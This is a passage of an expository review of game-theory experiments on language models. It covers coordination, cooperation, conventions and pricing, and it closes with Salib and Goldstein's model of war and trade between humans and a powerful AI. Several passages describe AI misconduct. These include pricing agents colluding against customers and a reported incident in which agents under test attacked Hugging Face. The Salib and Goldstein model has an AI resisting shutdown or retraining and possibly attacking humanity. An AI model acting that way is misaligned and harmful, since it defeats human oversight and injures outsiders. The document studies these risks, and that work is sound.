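The largest gaps between people and models in Nottingham came from three questions. In one, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two of the times. In another, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, but the models usually chose whichever place was listed first, which does little to help them match a partner who sees the list in a different order.

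The third question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Nearly all the people chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. When trying to match, the models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when choosing freely.

Aharon and colleagues found that setting GPT-oss to reason more didn't reliably improve its results and sometimes led to worse ones. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the shuffled list anyway.

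This makes some sense given Schelling's question about positive numbers, where too many options are unique in some way. Asked to pick from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. A model that thinks for longer can find more reasons why an option is special, but its partner may settle on a different option.

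A short cultural hint worked better. In one version, the prompt told each model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a human from Nottingham, and that it should choose what people there would like. Matching scores rose to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen, both above the human score of 2.18, and the mixed pool also reached the human level. On the question about times, the models almost always chose Saturday night, but the prompt didn't help with Florida. With high reasoning, GPT-oss also sometimes used the hint to choose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

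### Shared habit or reasoning about the other player

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island", to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model earned one point for each other model whose answer exactly matched its own, up to four per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84 points and the others between 1.64 and 1.71, so any two models matched on about 43% of the prompts on average. Commenters raised the question of whether models that matched had worked out what the others would say or simply had the same habits.

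All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. They matched less well on "An AI model", for which Grok 4 answered "Grok".

One commenter argued that the models' answers matched because of shared bias, with the models echoing common patterns in their training data without thinking about each other. The author replied that the models clearly understood the game, and quoted a passage in which Claude reasoned about which answer other models would converge on. But the author agreed that it would help to know what the models would have answered without being told to match.

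That comparison, which Mehta and colleagues made with people, is the right test. Comparing pairs of copies of one model with pairs of different models also helps, because copies share more tendencies.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran both comparisons. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match a partner, and some had to differ from one. People played with people and models with models. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

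| | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing freely** | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| **Trying to match** | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| **Trying to differ** | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Both explanations are partly right. Most of the agreement between copies existed before they were asked to match, so habit accounts for the models' lead over people. But the instruction to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Because copies disagreed less to begin with, their smaller gain removed about a third of their disagreements, compared with a fifth of people's.

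The answers also changed. When models chose a positive number freely, 7 was the most common answer and only 6% chose 1, but 79% chose 1 when the goal was to match. Habit alone can't explain that change, although it could explain why all five models in the LessWrong experiment chose 7.

Models varied widely around the averages. For one DeepSeek model, agreement between copies doubled from 37% when they chose freely to 74% when they tried to match. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 92% of the time whether choosing freely or trying to match, and 93% of the time when trying to differ, so their answers seem to have come almost entirely from habit. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when they tried to match (79%) than when they chose freely (89%).

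It is still unclear how much the models consider who their partner is. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that the partner was an identical copy and others that it was a person. Neither description changed agreement by more than about two percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. The models wrote about their partner differently but mostly gave the same answers.

What models write about their reasoning is also weaker evidence than was assumed in the LessWrong experiment. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning. Appeals to what a partner would choose, or to an option that stands out, were 68 percentage points more common when models were trying to match than when they were choosing freely. Agreement rose by only 14 points, so a model can evidently describe the right strategy and still give the answer it would have given when choosing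 freely.

Aharon and colleagues' scores suggest that habit plays an even larger role. In Nottingham, people scored 0.98 higher when trying to match than when choosing freely, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. These older models chose from short lists, which may have given them less chance to find a better answer.

### Copies that need to differ

Shared habits do harm when partners need to choose differently, as when a call drops and two people must decide who rings back. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model that were trying to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time, though some questions had thousands of possible answers. That rate fell to 12% when the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Models built to reason step by step were better than others at differing, but no better at matching.

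Reasoning can make copies of a model agree more often even when nothing rewards them for matching. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so in equilibrium the player in one of the two roles chooses each option half the time. Two copies independently playing that role should agree about half the time. When copies of Qwen3.8 27B answered immediately, they agreed between 60% and 77% of the time, depending on the prize. When they reasoned first, they agreed 99% of the time, presumably because each copy followed the same argument to the same conclusion.

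More recent models seem to handle both kinds of problem better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, telling each that its partner was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Several of the smaller models did well at matching but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. Size didn't predict which of the smaller models would succeed.

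Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that models can partly exploit the knowledge that they share an identity. Ballestero and colleagues' results make this doubtful as an explanation for matching, since telling a model that its partner was a copy changed little there. The ability also didn't carry over well to groups. When two teams of two or three copies played games with three options, nearly all the models fell below the equilibrium score in most games. (To save money, the researchers tested only the smaller models in teams.)

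Feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem for groups either. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of people with groups of models. Each group had to reach a target number together without talking, with members adjusting their own numbers based on feedback about the group. The models changed their numbers too often, which makes it harder for the other members to adjust.

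### People and models together

Models can coordinate among themselves as well as people do and still fail to coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues tried another prompt, which told models to choose the option most unlike the rest. On the question about places, the models then nearly all chose Ontario, the only option in Canada. Their score of 2.86 was almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but most of the people had chosen Florida. On the question about prizes, the models' most common choice became "win nothing".

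To test mixed groups, the researchers combined answers from people and from the larger GPT-oss model. In Nottingham, with no hint in the prompt, the matching score was 0.87 lower than for people alone, which puts it at about 1.31. If half the combined answers came from people and half from the model, half of all random pairs consisted of a person and a model. People matched one another well above chance, so the overall score could fall this low only if people and the model matched each other no more often than chance.

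The hint about culture reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. Mixed groups still did worse than people alone, even though the same hint had raised agreement among models above the human level. The prompt to pick the odd one out increased the loss in Nottingham to 1.04.

Some of the clues people use are missing from a model's prompt. When Ballestero and colleagues asked people to match on a month in an experiment on November 24, the most common answer was November, at 36%. The models most often answered January. Similarly, 47% of the people named Ford as a car manufacturer, while 98% of the models' answers were Toyota.

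Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people and models overcome such differences with practice. Their game lets partners send messages, which makes it easier than silent matching. Two partners see the same ten abstract figures, made of simple geometric shapes. One describes a figure and the other tries to pick it out. They learn whether they succeeded, then swap roles, for 50 rounds. The model was GPT-5, and the people didn't know whether their partner was human.

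Over the game, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 copies. Mixed pairs rose from 54% to only about 70%. People tended to use analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 gave long geometric descriptions. Most describers reused more of their earlier wording if it had worked, which is how Lewis expected precedent to work, but GPT-5 did not do this when it described a figure to a person.

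Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to write short analogies, as people do. It did, and began to build on its earlier successes, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people. Two kinds of player may therefore each form conventions easily among themselves but have difficulty forming them with each other.

### Dividing discs with a recorded partner

In all these games, the partners wanted the same thing. Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, which resembles the two-disc game described earlier and in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs of different values. Each player privately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

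Every division that both players agree on is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who departs from it turns an agreed disc into a loss. A board with five discs has 32 such divisions. The obvious division gives each disc to the player whose square is closer.

The researchers put GPT-oss in the blue role and scored it against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. They compared it with simple programs playing against the same recorded choices. The table shows total scores over ten boards, whose discs were worth 104 altogether.

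| Blue player | Blue's total | Orange's total (people) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| **GPT-oss** | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| **Give each disc to the closer player** | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| **Claim every disc** | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss behaved much like the distance-based program, and both it and the people it played with did better than people playing each other. The larger GPT-oss model earned about as much as the smaller one, but its human partners averaged 32.0 instead of 18.8 because the two sides disagreed about fewer discs. More reasoning made no consistent difference here either.

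However, a purely selfish blue player would have done best by claiming everything, because the recorded students had already given up discs worth almost half the total and couldn't respond by claiming more. If both players claim everything, each loses 20.8, so this strategy works only against a partner who gives up discs. GPT-oss gave up some of what it could have taken, but a model better at pursuing its own payoff might not. When the prompt told the larger model to maximise its own payoff, its average fell from 28.5 to 27.3, so it doesn't seem to have found the more profitable strategy.

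## Language models in social dilemmas, populations and markets

A social dilemma is a game like the prisoner's dilemma, with two or more players, in which a player gives up some payoff by cooperating. A model that matches its partner's answer in a coordination game makes no such sacrifice. As we saw, no focal point can make a selfish player cooperate in a single round. We now look at whether models cooperate anyway, and whether they stop once they have time to think.

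### Cooperation in a single round

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested four pairs of related models, each with one model that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Each player ends up with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends up with nothing and the other player has 300.

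They also used a public goods game with four players. Each player can put 100 points into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of the 100 points, but each of the others gets 50 too. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, but a player who keeps their 100 points while the other three contribute ends up with 250. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

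| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 95 | 96 |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 16 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 96 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 3 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3 | 23 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100 | 99 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking** | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google cooperated far less than their counterparts, but Claude barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

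GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than the amount of reasoning they do, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason through a set number of steps before choosing. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, and five or six steps had nearly the same effect. When they asked it to reflect on its first answer and choose again, cooperation fell by more than half.

The prompts gave the payoffs but did not tell the models what to aim for. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. If a model treats its task as earning as many points as possible, careful reasoning will lead it to defect, because defecting is the best choice for a selfish player in a single round. So reasoning may just make models better at pursuing a goal they have already adopted, rather than making them greedier, and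 Claude may have adopted a different goal.

Even a model that wants only points for itself could have a reason to cooperate if it expects its partner to choose as it does. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability *q*. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, giving is then worth 200*q* on average and keeping is worth 100*q* + 300(1 − *q*) = 300 − 200*q*, so giving looks better when *q* is above 3/4. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found something like this in seven frontier models, which cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the partner's choices correlated with their own. A model that cooperated for this reason would cooperate with people only if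 it thought their choices correlated with its own too.

### Defending a third party

In the earlier example with two strong players and a weak one, C was safe only if each strong player would punish a theft from C. Li and Shirado tested a small version of this situation. One participant took 30 points from another, who lost 50. A language model, which had lost nothing, could give up 6 points to take 30 from the thief.

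GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek-R1 paid every time, although it had never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. Oddly, GPT-4o punished the other player only 13 times in a similar game where the model itself was the victim.

So it is hard to predict from a model's generosity whether it will enforce a rule. The result is mildly encouraging for C, since bystanders gave something up to punish and had nothing to gain from it. But unlike the strong players in the earlier example, the model could not take a share of what the thief took.

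### When the same players meet again

Selfish players have more reason to cooperate if they will meet again. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds without telling the models how many rounds they would play. Groups of GPT-4o players kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 players cooperated only about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much. In groups with two players of each kind, cooperation started at about 58% and ended below 50%. The GPT-4o players contributed less as the game went on, and the o1 players contributed more. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

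Repetition alone did not make the o1 players cooperate, but they had no way to punish a particular free-rider, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could sanction individual players. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. The agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token contributed. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

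| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices for the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% |

People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The reasoning models all contributed less than the other models, which agrees with Li and Shirado's results. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, unlike GPT-4o, which contributed less when it reasoned in more steps. The high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o3-mini agents also earned less at higher effort, probably because they punished one another more. At high effort they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have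 had if nobody had contributed.

The models also used rewards and punishments differently from people. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Rarely punishing works well enough in a group of seven copies that all contribute anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that this behavior shows the models understand deterrence, and a determined free-rider could easily exploit a group that never punishes.

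### Forgiving and taking turns

A model's reaction to a defection reveals more about its strategy than its overall cooperation rate. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied such reactions in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, using models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they matched GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again, as the Grim strategy prescribes. When the prompt added that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after the defection.

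GPT-4 also behaved the same in the last round as in earlier ones, and changing the probability of another round made no difference. Not all models are like this. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a tournament in which a Gemini model cooperated only 2.2% of the time when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, while an OpenAI model kept cooperating. A 75% chance of ending means a discount factor of 0.25, and cooperation in the repeated dilemma worked through earlier needed at least 0.5. In theory, then, a selfish player should defect, as Gemini almost always did.

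Akata and colleagues' other main game was battle of the sexes, where matching on one option gives the first player 10 and the second 7, and matching on the other reverses the amounts. People who play it repeatedly often take turns, so each averages 8.5 a round. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated like this, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 and its partner 3.5.

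When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the next move of a partner who alternated in battle of the sexes, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't use the prediction when choosing its own move. It started alternating only when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing. In an experiment with 195 human participants, GPT-4 prompted this way matched its partners in battle of the sexes more often than plain GPT-4 did, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly. Predicting the partner's move helped in battle of the sexes, perhaps because the selfish choice there is also the cooperative one. A player whose partner alternates earns the most by alternating too.

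### Twenty-five models compared

Newer models still differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, collecting about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A meta-analysis that Affonso cites found that people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

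The comparison between those two models isn't fair, however. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only against scripted opponents, with one trial for each game and script. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that also played each other. A model that answers defection with defection will have a low cooperation rate if it meets many defectors, even if it would cooperate with a partner that cooperated. A more informative measure is how often a model cooperated given the other player's previous move.

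| | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models reward cooperation and punish defection, as Grim and tit-for-tat both do. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever happens.

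Affonso's results don't support the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. A likely reason these results differ from Li and Shirado's first experiment is that Affonso's games were repeated. A selfish player reasoning about a single round will defect, but reasoning about ten rounds with a partner who retaliates can lead it to cooperate in most of them. However, the o1 groups in Li and Shirado's repeated game mostly defected, so repetition can't fully explain the difference.

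Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. This seems overstated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's, so knowing the developer helps little with prediction unless it is Anthropic, whose six models ranged from 39% to 72%. Cooperation also changed sharply over time, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash series. Someone who replaced a model with its successor could therefore see a large change in cooperation without warning.

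The prompts also stated how many rounds there would be, so Affonso could see what models do when nobody can punish them any more. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, far above the 10% to 20% typical of people. Gemini behaved like the self-interested agent that Bostrom warned about. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have worked out that the last round is different. Affonso's data can't rule out the second explanation.

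Six other games tested coordination, and the models looked much more alike in these, each matching its partner between 62% and 85% of the time. The games were two versions of battle of the sexes, a focal-point game, matching pennies and two stag hunts, one with the same payoffs as the stag hunt worked through earlier. But Affonso combines all six games into one rate, and two players who both hunt hare match just as well as two who both hunt stag. We therefore can't tell from the rate whether the models reached the cooperative equilibrium or the safe one. A higher rate isn't clearly better either, because in matching pennies one player wants to mismatch.

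### What a model's choices are evidence of

Points in a game are worth nothing to a language model. When a model is told that it is in a study and asked for its choice, it might treat the question as a math exercise, or play the part of a decent person or a shrewd one. GPT-5 Nano's defections and Claude's generosity therefore don't show what goals these models have, if any.

Small changes in the setting can also greatly affect how much a model cooperates. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, contributing 94% of its tokens. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, and more often with partners who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated. The experiments differed in their games, the information they gave the model and its partners, and nobody has shown which of these explains the gap. *Large language models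 replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that a Llama model reproduced human patterns of cooperation, while a Qwen model stayed close to the predictions of Nash equilibrium. *More at Stake* (2026), a paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cites earlier findings that models are sensitive to the language of the prompt and the size of the incentives.

Rewording the games mostly left these results unchanged, though. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, reordered them, replaced points with dollars or coins and tried two cover stories, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote the game as a story, and Llama still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. But in every version the model read a short description of a game and chose an option, so these tests don't show whether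 it would do the same while running a business or managing a power grid.

Li and Shirado suggest that models cooperate readily because developers use human feedback to make them pleasant to deal with. If so, a high rate of cooperation reflects that feedback, and an indifferent, resource-seeking AI might have had nothing similar. The models that defected after reasoning are perhaps better evidence about such an AI. They suggest that a capable agent pursuing its own payoff will free-ride when nothing deters it, as the theory predicts.

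### Conventions in populations of models

A convention might spread differently through a population of models than through a population of people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues had given to people. Each model predicts its next partner's choice from a memory of its own past plays.

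The populations settled on shared names. More surprisingly, they settled on some names more often than others even when individual models had shown no preference at the start, which the researchers call collective bias. This could arise if models pick A and B equally often at first, but after a mismatch those that chose B switch more readily than those that chose A. Most populations would then end up with A, and no test of a single model's first choice would reveal this. Testing models one at a time may therefore not show which convention they will adopt together, which is a practical difficulty for anyone who hopes that AIs will adopt one that protects humans.

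Committed minorities could also overturn an established name, as they did among people. Estimates of how large the minority must be vary even more for human societies than in the naming experiments. Ashery and colleagues cite proposed thresholds of 30% to 40% for changing conventions about gender in corporate leadership, and other work in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off changes in language and society.

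Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recalled the game instead of playing it. The naming game is well known, and a model trained on descriptions of it would have learned that everyone ends up using the same name. They also argued that part of the result was trivial. Under the rules, a successful match affects which names a model keeps in its memory, so it is no surprise that the model picks the successful name again.

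In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that the memory rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that they wanted to see how models behave in an established experiment, not whether conventions arise under any conditions at all. They also pointed to the collective bias and the tipping points, which the objection about memory doesn't explain.

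The reply seems right about the memory rule. Repeating a name that worked explains why two partners stick to it, but not why a whole population prefers one name to another. The objection that models recall such games from their training data is harder to dismiss. A model that recalls how the games end may conform more quickly, and may give way more easily to a minority if its training data covered tipping points. But recalling that everyone eventually agrees doesn't help a model choose a particular name, so the collective bias is the more convincing finding. Recall is also a concern in the social dilemmas, since the prisoner's dilemma is at least as famous. Li and Shirado avoided telling models that their game was repeated, partly because the training data might have included the claim that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

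### High prices and the people who pay them

Sellers who keep their prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense. Suppose two firms each earn 6 a day if both charge a high price and 3 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 10, while the other earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both firms follow Grim, they can keep the price high as long as their discount factor is at least 4/7. Firms that set prices every day have a discount factor well above that. Customers can buy less, which limits how high the price can go, but they have no part in the arrangement and can't end it.

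Secret price agreements between firms are illegal in many countries, but software could have the same effect without any agreement. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues published an experiment with Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each will earn in the long run. Their programs set prices in a simulated market and learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude. After a price cut, the programs punished each other with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones, so they had found a milder version of a trigger strategy by trial and error.

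Such programs need long training, which makes them hard to use in a real market. A language model can start from plain-language instructions and work in many markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested language models as pricing agents in simulated markets. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly, it seems, to avoid a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which builds on the experiment, notes that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study this kind of collusion among language models.

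These experiments avoid one problem with the social dilemmas, because a pricing agent has an obvious goal, its firm's profit. But Fish and colleagues found that small, apparently harmless differences in the prompt's wording still changed how high prices went. The models' training data may also have included material on price wars and collusion, and a simulated market leaves out new competitors and regulators.

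The matching experiments showed that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so firms that all use the same model may reach high prices more easily. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines rivals that use different models.

AI agents have already cooperated to harm an outsider much more directly. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that was not involved in the test, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

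## War, trade and limits between humans and a powerful AI

Suppose humanity and a powerful AI are the only two players, and each may be able to destroy the other or at least permanently disempower it. Whether they live in peace then depends on what each would gain by attacking and what it expects the other to do.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this conflict under current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. They consider an AI of roughly human ability that plans ahead and has goals its owner doesn't share. The company that owns it gains nothing from resources the AI spends on its own goals, so it will want to shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI will want to prevent both. The police and the government would side with the company, so the AI would not be safe if it disabled only the company.

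In the model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other ignores | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | 3,000 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Each side gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 by attacking if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, though each would get three times as much if neither did. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, multiplied by 1,000. But the loser of a war can't punish anyone in a later round, so this game effectively has only one round.

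The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. That order assumes that the winner can use what the loser leaves behind, that fighting destroys some of it, and that striking is better than being struck. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the attacker's payoff fell below 3,000, a side that expected peace would have no reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the conflict, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The matrix therefore illustrates a danger but is not evidence of how likely it is.

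Threatening the AI with penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose humans gain 5,000 by exploiting an AI that obeys them, and the law shifts 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI then prefers obeying to a war that would bring it 1,000, and humans prefer the 3,500 they keep to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI. But this peace is fragile. If exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would keep the law, since they lose every unit it gains.

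### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner could get rid of the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals.

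In their example, each side gets 3 from a trade if both keep the contract. Without courts, a side that cheated would get 5 and its victim nothing, so this too would be a prisoner's dilemma. If courts make the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2 and both sides do best by keeping the contract.

Each side gains only 3 from a trade, far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but trade can continue indefinitely and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that many times, neither gains by attacking a partner who would have kept trading.

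However, the best reply to an attack is still to attack, so trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side and *p* the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *pV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too. The threshold falls to 50% at 6,000, the value of 2,000 trades, and to 10% at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation is risk-dominant in their model, but this is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000. Between 5,000 and 6,000, peaceful trade is an equilibrium that a cautious player would avoid. In laboratory experiments, people seldom cooperated in repeated games of that kind.

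They also leave out discounting, and write that including it would in general just require more trades. But with discounting, even endless trade may not be enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. This may be less demanding than it looks, since trades can follow one another quickly. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, an endless yearly income is worth 20 times its annual amount, so each year's trade would have to be worth more than a twentieth of the prize of a successful attack. Here that means more than 250 a year for each side, or about 84 trades.

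That prize may also grow. In the model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it strikes, even if it has already earned more by trading. A real attacker would keep its earlier earnings and could also seize what the other side had gained from trade. Keeping the peace therefore requires future trade to stay worth more than what an attacker could take at the time.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would be useful even if they changed no payoffs, because they could serve as a focal point. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter's announcement revealed little because the hunter lost nothing by making it. Humans who meant to attack anyway would lose something by granting AIs rights, so granting them would be better evidence that humans intended to trade. The AI's intentions would be harder to judge. A record of honest trading would be some evidence, but an AI waiting for a better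 moment to attack would also have reason to trade honestly until then.

### What humans would have to sell

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent towards one another. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. People generally have something to offer each other, but an advanced AI might have no use for human workers. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would then stop protecting humans.

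They reply that human work could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. AIs may be slow to master some physical tasks, or lack the data to learn them. Even an AI that was better at everything might benefit from hiring people, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power to find primes.

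This works only if people don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. An AI that was short of chips could pay its human workers in food and energy, which it could spare. But if it was short of energy, it would have reason to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. They suggest that a powerful AI could overcome this shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and would then be short of chips instead. That may happen, but it would be risky to make human safety depend on it.

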